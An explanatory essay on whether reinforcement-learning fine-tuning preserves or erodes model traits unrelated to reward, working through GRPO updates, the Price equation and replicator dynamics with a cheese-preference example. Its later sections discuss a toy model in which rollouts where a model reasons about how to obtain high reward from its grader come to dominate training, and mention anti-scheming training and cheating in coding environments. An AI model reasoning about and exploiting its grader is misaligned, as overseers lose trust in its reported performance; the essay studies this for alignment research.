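# Whether circuits unrelated or weakly related to reward survive training

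## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by scoring its outputs. A language model writes an answer, a checking procedure gives the answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers routinely use this method late in building language models, often on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. By that stage, a model already has many habits and preferences that have nothing to do with the reward, and what happens to them is far from settled.

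Suppose a model is partway through such training on arithmetic, and at an earlier stage it learned to like certain cheeses. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a similar preference, for six listed cheeses over six European ones, into an open-weight model in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. "Like" here means only that the model, offered cheddar or brie, nearly always picks cheddar, and makes no claim about what the model feels. The arithmetic reward depends only on the final number, and no training question mentions cheese. After ten thousand more updates, does the model still pick cheddar? If not, is whatever made it pick cheddar still in the model?

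A policy is the trained network seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for any given input. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation, such as recognising the names of cheeses and raising the scores of the favoured ones. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, use the broader term "cognitive pattern" for any computation inside an AI that influences its actions. Their example is a circuit that makes reaching for trash more probable when trash is nearby.

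A trait is any measurable property of a policy's outputs or internal activity. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, define this precisely with a scoring function that assigns a number to every pair of prompt and output. The score might be 1 if the output picks cheddar and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level is the average score over a set of prompts and outputs, each weighted by its probability. They distinguish output-level traits, which can be measured from the text alone, from activation-level traits, which require looking at the network's internal activity as it processes the text. The trait level also depends on the prompts. Our model's level of cheddar-picking might be 98% on questions about cheese, while on arithmetic questions there is nothing to measure. Soubki and colleagues measure traits on a separate set of prompts from the ones they train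 on, so a trait level can change even when training never includes the questions that reveal it.

### One update, worked through

A rollout is one complete output that the training program samples from the policy. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the program samples four rollouts. The model sometimes represents crates of cheddar internally while it multiplies, and it does so in two of the four.

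| Rollout | Answer | Mentions cheddar | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | yes | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 102 | no | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 96 | yes | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 112 | no | 0 | −0.5 |

The last column holds the advantage: how much better a rollout scored than a baseline. The baseline here is the average reward of the four, 0.5, so the right answers come out at +0.5 and the wrong ones at −0.5. A policy-gradient method raises the probability of outputs with positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with negative advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the policy-gradient method that takes its baseline from other rollouts for the same prompt, as in the table. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive its core in the form

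$$\hat g = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid x)$$

where $R$ is the number of rollouts, $r_i$ the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar r$ the group's average reward, and $\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x)$ the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives to output $a_i$ on prompt $x$. The term after the advantage is a direction in the space of weights, the one that would make that output more likely. (Many implementations also divide the advantages by the spread of the group's rewards. That would turn ±0.5 into ±1 here and leave the signs alone.)

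The update can be calculated by hand for a policy with a single weight $\theta$ and a $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ chance of a right answer. At $\theta = 0$ the chance is 50%, and a small increase in $\theta$ raises the log-probability of a right answer at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of a wrong answer at the same rate. Each rollout contributes its advantage times the rate for its answer. That is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a right rollout and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 for a wrong one, because increasing $\theta$ also makes a wrong answer less likely. The average is therefore 0.25. With a step size of 1, far larger than anyone would use on a real model, $\theta$ moves from 0 to 0.25 and the chance of a right answer rises to about 56%. If all four rollouts had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and this prompt would not have changed $\theta$.

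The reward arrives only at the end of a rollout, so, as Mishra and colleagues show, GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in that rollout the same advantage. The decisive step of the multiplication therefore gets the same credit as the idle remark about cheddar. The update makes that remark more likely in rollout 1 and a similar remark less likely in rollout 3. If the two remarks depend on the weights in about the same way, these changes roughly cancel. If both rollouts had happened to be right, the changes would have added up, even though the remarks would have contributed no more to the answer.

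After the update, the program draws fresh rollouts from the changed policy. This is called on-policy training. Because the policy generates its own training data, a habit that has become rarer also appears less often in the rollouts for the next update. Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy, often the model at the start of the run. According to *The post-training instrument cluster*, a guide to monitoring such runs, one reason for the penalty is that unrestrained movement can destroy capabilities that the base model had. The penalty usually compares the two policies on the training rollouts, so in an arithmetic run it keeps arithmetic answers close to what they were but does not directly constrain answers about cheese.

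### Four cases under one question

"Does an unrewarded trait survive?" runs together situations that may well have different answers.

The model in the table expresses its trait during training. If cheddar appears equally often in right and wrong answers over the whole run, the trait is reward-neutral, meaning its presence is statistically independent of reward. In any one group of four answers, cheddar may still appear mostly in the right ones, just as a fair coin can land heads seven times in ten tosses. Change caused by this sampling noise is called drift.

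Suppose the model tends to picture crates of cheddar when it works slowly, and slow workings are right slightly more often than quick ones. Cheddar then correlates weakly with reward, although the checker would give the same score to a slow working about bricks. Soubki and colleagues call the resulting rise in the trait "trait hitchhiking". They use the same term for a fall, which would follow if the crates tended to accompany slips in carrying digits. The reward function does not include the trait in either case.

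The example that opened this section is a different case, because no training input activates the circuit that favours cheddar. That circuit switches on only when a question names cheeses, and the model never brings up cheese while doing arithmetic. Soubki and colleagues illustrate a limiting case with a toy policy, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions for each. If no prompt-action pair displays a trait, the trait can neither rise nor fall. This is close to true by definition, since there is no output with the trait to make more or less probable. The cheese case is harder because outputs that favour cheddar do exist, but the training prompts don't elicit them. A network uses the same weights for many prompts, so an update computed from multiplication problems can still alter what the model says about cheese.

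The cheese circuit may also help the model earn reward. Picking cheddar over brie involves comparing options and settling on one, and a model that answers multiple-choice arithmetic questions may use some of the same machinery. Updates that improve the arithmetic would then act on the circuit directly. They might preserve it, or they might reshape it into something that serves the arithmetic better and no longer favours cheddar. A real preference probably mixes these situations, with some of its parts inactive during training and others active.

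### What it means for a circuit to be gone

"Survive" is as loose a word as "unrewarded". After ten thousand updates, the model may pick cheddar less often, which is a change in behaviour. The circuit may also have lost influence over outputs because the rest of the network uses its result differently. The circuit is erased only if the weights that carried out the computation have changed so much that they no longer do so.

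A behaviour can become rare even though the circuit behind it is unchanged. Suppose the cheese circuit adds 4 points to the score of "cheddar" relative to "brie", and the same formula as before turns scores into probabilities. The model picks cheddar 98% of the time, compared with 50% if the circuit were removed. Arithmetic training then gives the model a strong tendency towards short answers, which adds 6 points to the score of "brie", the shorter word. Cheddar's relative score is now 4 − 6 = −2, so the model picks it about 12% of the time, although every weight in the cheese circuit is the same as before. Removing the tendency towards short answers would bring cheddar back to 98%.

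The circuit's influence has also changed, though less obviously. Mallen and Shlegeris define a pattern's influence as how much the probabilities of the AI's actions would differ without it. Before the arithmetic training, removing the cheese circuit would have lowered cheddar's probability by 48 percentage points. Afterwards, removing it lowers the probability by only about 12 percentage points, from 12% to a fraction of one per cent, although the circuit still adds its 4 points. Influence could also fall to zero with most of the circuit intact, if the network still recognised and ranked cheeses but its later parts stopped using the result.

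A circuit may also decay while the behaviour continues, because another part of the network has come to produce it.

A test that only samples outputs can show that a behaviour has become rare, but not why. To measure a circuit's influence, researchers have to intervene, for example by switching the circuit off and seeing what changes. To establish that it has been erased, they have to examine the weights or find evidence of how easily the old behaviour returns. A suppressed preference can reappear once a new kind of prompt or a little further training lifts the suppression, whereas the model would have to relearn an erased one.

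### Why the answer matters

The cheese preference in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment stands in for more serious dispositions. It was one rule of a written constitution that also told the model to be honest and to avoid harm, and they included it because the original model didn't have it, which made it easy to measure. Developers give models serious dispositions too, and then often go on training them for other purposes. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses the term "pre-RL alignment checkpoint" for the alignment-relevant properties a model carries into heavy reinforcement learning. If those properties survive, the work done before reinforcement learning matters a lot. If they erode, developers have to keep renewing them. One way to do that is to mix a small share of data on beneficial traits into an otherwise standard reinforcement-learning run, as OpenAI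 did in an experiment.

Some evidence from production models favours survival. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), with no reinforcement learning. The two sets scored similarly on alignment dilemmas, refusals, cheating in a coding environment and a sample of user prompts. The team had expected them to differ, and it does not extend the claim to other model families or to future Geminis. The comparison also doesn't show why the scores were similar. Reinforcement learning may have barely affected these behaviours, or some of its rewards may have happened to preserve them.

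Khursheed and colleagues, reviewing the wider literature, call it unclear whether alignment properties survive further reinforcement learning, and cite reports on both sides. The reports are hard to compare partly because they concern different kinds of later training. In one, anti-scheming training (meant to stop a model from covertly pursuing its own aims) degraded only slightly when reinforcement learning for capabilities followed. In another, some effects of early alignment training washed out under later capabilities training. Wash-out here means erosion by neutral training, which neither rewards nor opposes the trait. In a third, a small fraction of conflicting data erased such effects, but that is opposing training, which rewards behaviour contrary to the trait. A disposition might easily survive neutral training but not opposing training.

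The question also matters for unwanted dispositions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* gives some reason to doubt that a developer can remove a model's bad habit just by training it enough on useful work. It describes a verbal tic that spread beyond the one personality setting in which training had rewarded it.

### Two intuitions

According to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion of why traits become more or less common. Two of these arguments come naturally to most people who consider the question, and they lead to opposite conclusions.

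One possible answer is that training removes circuits that don't contribute to reward. Mallen and Shlegeris describe reinforcement learning as a selection process, in which patterns gain influence when the behaviour they cause leads to their own selection. A pattern that contributes nothing has no such support. It also shares a network with patterns that do contribute, and these are under constant pressure to improve. The cheese circuit might fire at the wrong moment once in a thousand problems and spoil an answer, or it might occupy capacity that arithmetic could use. Either effect would be tiny, but training could act on it over ten thousand updates. Mallen and Shlegeris treat a shortfall in fitness as counting against a motivation without ruling it out.

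The other intuition is that training leaves unused circuits unchanged. Each update is computed from particular rollouts and their advantages, with no separate check for useless parts of the network. On this view, reward reinforces the computations that produced a good rollout but need not become the policy's goal. A circuit that played no part in any rollout gives the updates nothing to correct. Being useless does not by itself change a circuit's weights, however many updates there are.

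The first depends on the idle circuit at least occasionally reducing reward or using capacity that the network is short of. The second depends on the circuit being reasonably separate from the parts that training does change, and how far the inside of a large network divides up that way is an empirical question.

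## What the average update does to a trait

Both intuitions are about what thousands of small updates add up to. Evolutionary biologists have an exact way to add up such changes. In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits the change in the average value of a trait in a population, from one generation to the next, into two parts. Soubki and colleagues show that the equation also holds for a policy in training, with outputs in place of organisms.

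### Accounting for a change in a trait

Let $P_t(x,a)$ be the probability of meeting prompt $x$ and answering it with output $a$ at step $t$, and let $s_t(x,a)$ be the trait score of that pair. In this notation the trait level is $T_t=\mathbb{E}_t[s_t]$, where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average weighted by $P_t$. An update changes the probability of each pair by a ratio

$$w(x,a)=\frac{P_{t+1}(x,a)}{P_t(x,a)}$$

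so an output that becomes 12% more likely has $w=1.12$. The average of $w$ under the old policy is always 1, because multiplying every old probability by its ratio gives the new probabilities, and those add up to 1. (This assumes that no output goes from zero probability to a positive one.) The trait level after the update is then

$$T_{t+1}=\sum_{x,a}P_t\,w\,s_{t+1}=\mathbb{E}_t[w\,s_t]+\mathbb{E}_t[w\,\Delta s]$$

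where $\Delta s=s_{t+1}-s_t$ is the change in the score of one and the same pair. Subtract $T_t=\mathbb{E}_t[s_t]$ from both sides. Since $w$ averages 1, the difference $\mathbb{E}_t[w\,s_t]-\mathbb{E}_t[s_t]$ is the covariance of $w$ and $s_t$, and the result is the Price equation:

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)+\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta s]$$

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when outputs that display the trait gain probability at the expense of outputs that don't. In the arithmetic example, the update raised the chance of a right answer from 50% to 56%, so right answers have $w=1.12$ and wrong ones $w=0.88$. Suppose that cheddar was somewhat more common in right answers to begin with:

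| Output | Probability before | $w$ | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, mentions cheddar | 30% | 1.12 | 33.6% |
| Right, no cheddar | 20% | 1.12 | 22.4% |
| Wrong, mentions cheddar | 20% | 0.88 | 17.6% |
| Wrong, no cheddar | 30% | 0.88 | 26.4% |

Cheddar rises from 50% to 51.2% of outputs, an increase equal to the covariance of 0.012. If all four outputs had started at 25%, the covariance would have been zero and cheddar would have stayed at 50%.

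The second term, transmission, covers changes in the score of an unchanged output. It is zero for a trait that one can read off the text, since a sentence that mentions cheddar still mentions it after the weights change, but it can be nonzero for a trait inside the network. For example, the cheese circuit's activity while the model processes the sentence "I'd take the cheddar" might fall from 4 to 3 even though the sentence remains exactly as probable as before. All of that change is transmission, and a survey of outputs would not detect it. The first term therefore corresponds roughly to a behaviour becoming rare, and transmission to a circuit decaying. The correspondence is imperfect because activity along a fixed direction in the network can also fall when the network starts to represent the same thing along a slightly different direction. To avoid this ambiguity in their work on internal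 features, Soubki and colleagues froze the layers up to the point of measurement, which made transmission zero but also ruled out any decay of the features they were tracking.

The Price equation has no term for reward. The ratio $w$ includes every effect of the update, whether it came from the reward, a KL penalty or weights that arithmetic and cheese questions share. If ten thousand arithmetic updates make the model pick brie, the change appears in the Price equation as a negative covariance on cheese questions, which is correct but doesn't explain why the model changed.

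Nor does the equation forecast. Computing $w$ requires the updated policy, and by then one could simply measure the trait. Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting mechanism for this reason, though a useful one, and in small language models its estimates closely matched the changes they measured. A forecast needs a further assumption about how $w$ depends on reward. The simplest is that an output's probability grows in proportion to its advantage,

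$$w=1+\eta\,(r-\bar r)$$

with $r$ the output's reward, $\bar r$ the average reward and $\eta$ the learning rate (the step size). The selection term then equals $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,s)$. Under this assumption the average update leaves a reward-neutral trait where it is, and moves a weakly reward-correlated trait slowly in the direction of the correlation.

### Credit for the whole rollout

A common account of GRPO seems to contradict this. According to *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on training language models to act in simulated environments, GRPO reinforces every action token in a successful rollout and suppresses every action token in a failed one. If so, GRPO would seem to strengthen any useless habits of a model that succeeds often.

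Every token in a rollout shares one advantage, so a successful rollout reinforces any pointless habit it contains. Failed rollouts discourage the same habit, and the two effects cancel on average if the habit is equally common in successes and failures. For example, a model might get 80 of 100 rollouts right and show the habit in half of the successes and half of the failures. Each success has an advantage of +0.2 and each failure −0.8. The 40 successes with the habit contribute 40 × 0.2 = 8, and the 10 failures with it contribute 10 × −0.8 = −8, for a net of zero.

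The cancellation is general. At some point in a rollout the model has written a context $c$ and picks the next token $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid c)$. Let $q(c,a)$ be the expected reward after that pick and $b$ the baseline. The average contribution of this choice to the update is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid c)\,\big(q(c,a)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid c)=\sum_a\big(q(c,a)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid c)$$

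If the choice of token doesn't affect the expected reward, $q(c,a)$ is the same for every token and factors out of the sum. This leaves the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. Mishra and colleagues use the same fact to show that subtracting a baseline does not bias the update.

The condition applies to a choice given everything the model has already written. In the earlier hitchhiking example, mentions of cheddar accompanied slow working. Once the model is working slowly, the expected update to the choice to mention cheddar is zero, so mentions of cheddar become more common only because slow working does. This limits how far a trait can hitchhike, as a later numerical example shows.

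An irrelevant token does receive noise. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) gives an example of two responses that differ only in their last token, where GRPO assigns the eight shared tokens advantages of opposite signs. The paper rightly treats the shared advantage as a high-variance estimate of each token's contribution, not as a deterministic error. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits a token's update into a part due to that token and a part due to all the others, and the second part dominates when the token has little influence on the outcome. *Option-GRPO* (2026) similarly concludes that the code connecting a program's real decisions adds variance unaligned with the reward. Such noise produces drift with no preferred direction.

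Tokens differ in how much they matter. *EP-GRPO* (2026) took 2,460 mathematics problems that a GRPO-trained model had answered correctly and randomly replaced 5% of the tokens in each solution. Accuracy fell more than 3.5 times as much when the replaced tokens were the ones the model had been least certain about as when they were the ones it had been most certain about. The paper also found that wrong tokens in correct solutions often had positive advantages, and that correct tokens in failed solutions often had negative ones. This confirms that credit is assigned poorly within a rollout, but it does not show that the errors add up in one direction.

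Most real implementations clip large changes in a token's probability when they reuse a batch of rollouts for several updates. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* points out that clipping leaves some combinations of advantage and probability change unbounded. Credit and blame therefore may not balance exactly in later updates on the same batch.

#### The agent and the fridge

The most vivid case for the opposing view is a rollout in *TRIAGE*. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, an agent had to put a cool apple in the garbage can. It opened the fridge, found no apple, and then examined the same fridge fifteen times in a row. After searching some cabinets and countertops, it found an apple, cooled it and threw it away. Annotators classed 20 of the rollout's 34 segments (each a single action in the environment) as regressions, meaning steps that did harm or repeated an earlier step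 without yielding new information. GRPO gives all 34 the same positive advantage. *TRIAGE* predicts that after thousands of such rollouts, the policy would tend to begin every task with idle inspections.

That prediction holds only if the loop is more common in successes than in failures, and there is little reason to expect this. An agent staring at a fridge isn't looking for the apple, so it will more often run out of steps. The hand-labelled data in *TRIAGE* weakly support this reasoning. Regressions made up 35 of the 94 segments from successful rollouts (37%) and 20 of the 41 from failed rollouts (49%). The comparison is only suggestive, because the rollouts come from three different environments and the researchers chose some of them to span a range of outcomes.

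Better evidence is that plain GRPO shortened rollouts. In ALFWorld, the average completed rollout fell from 43.9 segments before training to 24.45 after. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent tended to re-click attributes it had already selected, the average fell from 14.8 to 8. Some of this drop must come from better searching rather than fewer loops, but a method that systematically taught agents to loop should have made rollouts longer.

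Uniform credit slows training, but the noise seems to delay the removal of a harmful habit without reversing it. The fridge loop comes from a GRPO run, so training had not yet eliminated such behaviour. When the researchers used a second language model to label segments and penalised the regressions, average lengths fell further, to 21.9 and 6.82 segments. Success in ALFWorld rose from 79.6% to 87.5%, while doubling the number of plain GRPO steps raised it only to 83.7%.

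### How fast selection removes a trait

How long it takes to remove a trait depends on the reward gap, how common the trait is and the update rule. In the simplest case, one parameter $\theta$ sets the trait's frequency, $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and rollouts with the trait earn $D$ less on average than those without. $D$ includes the reward effects of everything $\theta$ switches on, so if $\theta$ turns on slow working along with the cheddar, any effect of the slow working is included too.

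Average reward falls by $D$ for each unit of $p$, and $p$ changes with $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. The plain gradient therefore lowers $\theta$ at the rate $\eta D\,p(1-p)$. Turning that back into a change in frequency brings in the factor $p(1-p)$ a second time:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta D\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The natural gradient is a variant that divides the update by the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to the parameter. Here the Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, so one of the two factors cancels:

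$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta D\,p(1-p)$$

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a type's share grows or shrinks in proportion to its advantage over the population average. It also follows from the assumption about $w$ above, because a trait at frequency $p$ with a reward gap of $D$ has a covariance with reward of exactly $-D\,p(1-p)$. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) both derive the link between natural gradients and replicator dynamics. The second calls the plain softmax gradient a "warped" version of the same process (softmax turns scores into probabilities). *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) also obtains the replicator equation, with extra terms for sampling noise.

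With a learning rate of 0.1, integrating the two equations gives these numbers of steps:

| Reward gap $D$ | Fall in frequency | Natural gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% to 1% | 48 | 1,900 |
| 0.5 | 1% to 0.1% | 46 | 18,000 |
| 0.02 | 10% to 1% | 1,200 | 47,000 |
| 0.02 | 1% to 0.1% | 1,160 | 450,000 |

The absolute numbers mean little because they scale with an arbitrary learning rate. Part of the difference between the two columns also comes from units, since the plain rule is four times slower at the same nominal rate even at a frequency of 50%. The pattern within each column is more informative. When the gap is 25 times smaller, the same change in frequency takes 25 times longer. Each tenfold fall in frequency takes about as long as the previous one under the natural gradient, but about ten times as long under the plain gradient.

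The average update to a rare trait is small because the trait seldom appears in the rollouts used to compute the update. Geodesic likewise decomposes the plain softmax update, so that the change in an option's score is its advantage multiplied by the probability of sampling it. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) finds that a rare action receives a proportionally larger update each time the policy samples it, but the policy samples it so seldom that the average update is still small.

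Language-model training follows neither rule exactly. Soubki and colleagues, for example, used Adam and AdamW, optimisers that rescale each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients. Even so, a slightly harmful trait can plausibly fall to a fraction of one per cent and then stay there for the rest of a run. By the same arithmetic, a slightly helpful trait that starts out rare may take longer to spread than the run lasts. If a circuit spoils one answer in a thousand, as in the first of the two intuitions, selection against it would act on a gap of at most 0.001.

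### When the trait is only a label

In the one-parameter case, a trait with any lasting advantage eventually takes over completely. A trait can also be just a label on outputs that each have their own adjustable score, as in the tabular simulation by Soubki and colleagues, which has 8,192 prompt-action pairs. A hidden quality determines how often an action earns reward, and they assigned the trait at random but with a chosen correlation to that quality. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

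How far can such a trait go? A KL penalty gives a clean answer. Suppose training maximises average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one output to another can bring no gain, so $r(a)-\beta\log\big(\pi(a)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\big)$ must be the same for every output $a$. Solving for $\pi$ gives

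$$\pi^*(a)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

The average update multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. The ratio between the probabilities of two right answers therefore stays the same, even if only one of them mentions cheddar. A trait equally common among right and wrong answers keeps exactly the same frequency, however strong the optimisation.

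Now suppose that the trait appears in 15% of correct outputs and 5% of incorrect ones, and that half of all outputs were correct at first. With a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, a weaker penalty moves the policy as follows:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Correct outputs | Outputs with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 12.3% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 13.8% |
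| 0.1 | almost 100% | 15% |

The trait can't exceed 15%, because it appears in 15% of the correct outputs and training treats all correct outputs the same. If the model had been right 90% of the time from the start, the trait would have started at 14% and could have risen by only one percentage point.

This result also holds without the penalty. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) shows that natural gradient training multiplies each action's initial probability by an exponential of that action's accumulated value. For a single choice with fixed rewards, $k$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ produce the KL-regularised optimum with $\beta=1/(\eta k)$.

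Under the plain softmax gradient, however, the average update can change a reward-neutral trait. Suppose a policy gives 30% probability to one correct answer that mentions cheddar and 5% to each of six correct answers that don't. Two wrong answers, one with cheddar and one without, have 20% each. Cheddar is reward-neutral because it appears in half of the correct outputs and half of the incorrect ones, weighted by probability. But the plain gradient raises each correct output's score in proportion to its probability, so the cheddar answer's score rises six times as fast as that of each other correct answer. At a learning rate of 0.1, the expected update in the first step raises cheddar from 50% to about 50.15%. The earlier proof of a zero expected update doesn't apply because the policy here chooses among whole answers, rather than choosing separately whether to mention cheddar.

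Geodesic describes this as a rich-get-richer dynamic and proves that, of two equally rewarded best options, the one that starts out more probable keeps increasing its lead as long as a worse option remains. How far the lead grows is less clear. In Geodesic's simulations the initially more probable option comes to dominate, but the proof in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* shows only that the policy concentrates on the best options, not how it ends up divided among them. Either way, the effect depends on the probability of individual outputs, so a trait spread thinly over many phrasings can lose ground to one expressed in a single likely phrase.

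### Why a network lies between the two cases

A language model has far too many possible outputs to keep a separate score for each, as a table would, and they all depend on shared weights. Mishra and colleagues measured the gradients from eight rollouts for one prompt while training a small model, Nemotron-4B, with GRPO on school mathematics. The gradients could in principle have spanned seven independent directions, but most of their strength lay in about two. This would be expected if the rollouts depend largely on the same weights, though it doesn't show how far an update on one prompt carries over to another.

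Some traits may depend on a single internal direction, such as one that raises the score of "cheddar" wherever cheese comes up. These are close to the one-parameter case. Others may be set phrases that the model produces only in a particular kind of solution, which makes them closer to a label. Most traits probably combine the two.

This difference greatly affects any prediction of how common the trait will become. With the earlier figures of 15% and 5%, rollouts with the trait are correct 75% of the time and the others about 47%, a gap of 0.28. If the trait is a label, its frequency stops at 15%. If one parameter switches the model between two complete ways of working, only one of which involves the trait, and the gap stays the same, natural gradient training at a rate of 0.1 raises the trait's frequency from 10% to 90% in about 160 steps, and then towards 100%. The correlation at the start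 of training is the same in both cases, so a researcher would need to know something about the mechanism, or observe how the trait's frequency changes during training, to tell them apart.

A circuit that influences many outputs resembles the switch, and Geodesic has a toy model for this too. The policy is a mixture of internal patterns, each with its own probabilities of succeeding and failing at a task. Training responds to the average reward of the actions that a pattern produces. One pattern mostly fails. Two others succeed equally often during training, but only one of them keeps behaving well in new situations. All the simulated runs look the same from outside during training. Which successful pattern ends up dominant depends on which was more common at the start. Geodesic warns that the exact dynamics rely on the softmax form of the policy and that toy models don't prove that language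 models behave this way.

### Two routes to the same reward

So far the reward gap has been fixed, but in practice a way of working that is poor at first may improve with use. *Physics of RL*, a post that sets out a mathematical toy model, includes this improvement. It separates reward-seeking rollouts, in which the model being trained reasons about how to obtain a high reward and acts on that reasoning, from all others. In the others, the model relies on "local" skills, which are habits that work in a particular training environment without any thought of reward. The post is about when reward-seeking rollouts take over, but its author notes that the same analysis would fit other patterns that help in enough of the training environments.

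Each route has a skill, which is the average reward the model earns when it takes that route. The difference between the two skills is the skill gap, which corresponds to $D$. Each skill also has a learnability, which determines how quickly it improves, and it improves faster the more often the policy takes that route. Both skills can eventually reach the same ceiling. A route that is behind gets less practice and falls further behind, but once both routes are near the ceiling, the gap is so small that selection has little effect.

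In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts out more skilled than local habits and they don't catch up too quickly, or if it starts equally skilled and improves fast enough to pull ahead. Otherwise, the model settles on local habits and reward-seeking stays rare.

More environments change the odds through transfer, the extent to which learning in one environment carries over to others. The post assumes that the contributions from different environments add up. When all environments are alike, the model reduces to the single-environment case with higher effective learnabilities. A skill that transfers is learned faster with every added environment, while a skill that only works locally has to be learned afresh each time. The inclination to reason about reward can also transfer. If everything transferred and added up, a pattern with an advantage of 0.02 in each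 of 25 environments would spread as fast as one with an advantage of 0.5 in a single environment. Real training runs usually divide a fixed number of rollouts among their environments, so the general pattern gains no speed in absolute terms, but each local habit is practiced in a smaller share of the rollouts.

According to the post, reward-seeking wins once the number of environments passes a threshold that depends on its starting probability. The lower that probability, the higher the threshold, and the relation is roughly linear on a log-log plot. Simulations with varied environments gave qualitatively the same result, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills. If this is right, a circuit weakly related to reward in every environment may do better in diverse training than one that matters a lot in a single environment.

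None of this has been tested on a real model yet, and the author acknowledges how much the post assumes. It treats reward-seeking as one quantity, sorts every rollout into one of two kinds, and assumes that improving one route does not help the other. The last assumption is especially doubtful, since a model that thinks about its grader still has to do the arithmetic. The author proposes testing the framework on language models with engineered skill gaps, first in single environments to see whether the predicted S-shaped curves appear, and then in combinations of environments.

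Readers of the post raised a different problem, which is that the model leaves out how much learning each skill requires. One commenter argued that skills are hard to acquire, so if one general skill can replace many local ones, training should converge on it however rare it was at first, because it gives the same performance with less learning. The same reasoning can also favor local skills. If reward-seeking only works on top of them, it requires extra learning, and training should improve the local skills instead. Within a single environment, the local habit may be easier to learn anyway. Another reader thought it quite plausible that drives tied to a specific context make the best strategies easier to notice and learn, which would weaken the case for general patterns.

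The objection about penalties applies beyond reward-seeking. Neither the replicator equation nor the plain softmax gradient penalizes a circuit that does nothing. If training a real network works against idle circuits, the cause must be something these equations leave out, such as a penalty on long reasoning, a term that shrinks all weights at every step, or competition for limited capacity.

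## What chance, convergence and the policy's own sampling do to a trait

Under the plain softmax gradient, as Geodesic proved, the commoner of two equally rewarded best answers extends its lead as long as a worse one remains, even without sampling noise. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, write the gradient for the score $\theta(a)$ of an option $a$ as $\pi(a)\,(r(a)-\bar r)$, its probability times the amount by which its reward beats the policy's average reward $\bar r$. If options $a$ and $b$ have probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$ and both earn $r$, the difference between their scores changes at the rate

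$$\frac{d(\theta_a-\theta_b)}{dt}=\eta\,(p_a-p_b)\,(r-\bar r)$$

If both options fall short of the average, the sign flips and the commoner one loses ground.

The same formula determines how far the lead grows. For two equally good answers $a$ and $b$, each score rises in proportion to its answer's probability, so $d\theta_a/d\theta_b=e^{\theta_a-\theta_b}$, which means $e^{-\theta_a}-e^{-\theta_b}$ stays constant. The sum of all the scores also stays constant, so as the scores of the worse answers fall without limit, the score of at least one of the best answers must rise without limit. Because the difference above is constant, only the most common of the best answers can have a score that does this, and the scores of the others level off. With exact gradients and a separate score for every answer, the probability of the most common of the best answers therefore approaches 1.

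"Eventually" can be a long time. Suppose a policy starts with 40% on a right answer that mentions cheddar, 20% on a right answer that mentions brie and 40% on a wrong answer. Right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and the learning rate is 0.1:

| Updates | Wrong | Right, cheddar | Right, brie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 60 | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| 220 | 3% | 81% | 16% |
| 770 | 0.8% | 89% | 10% |
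| 25,000 | 0.02% | 98% | 2% |

Brie at first gains probability from the wrong answer, then loses probability to cheddar. The loss slows because $r-\bar r$ for a right answer equals the share of wrong answers, which is shrinking toward zero. A run that stopped after a few hundred updates would leave brie with a sizeable share. The natural gradient would have kept the two right answers at a 2:1 ratio throughout.

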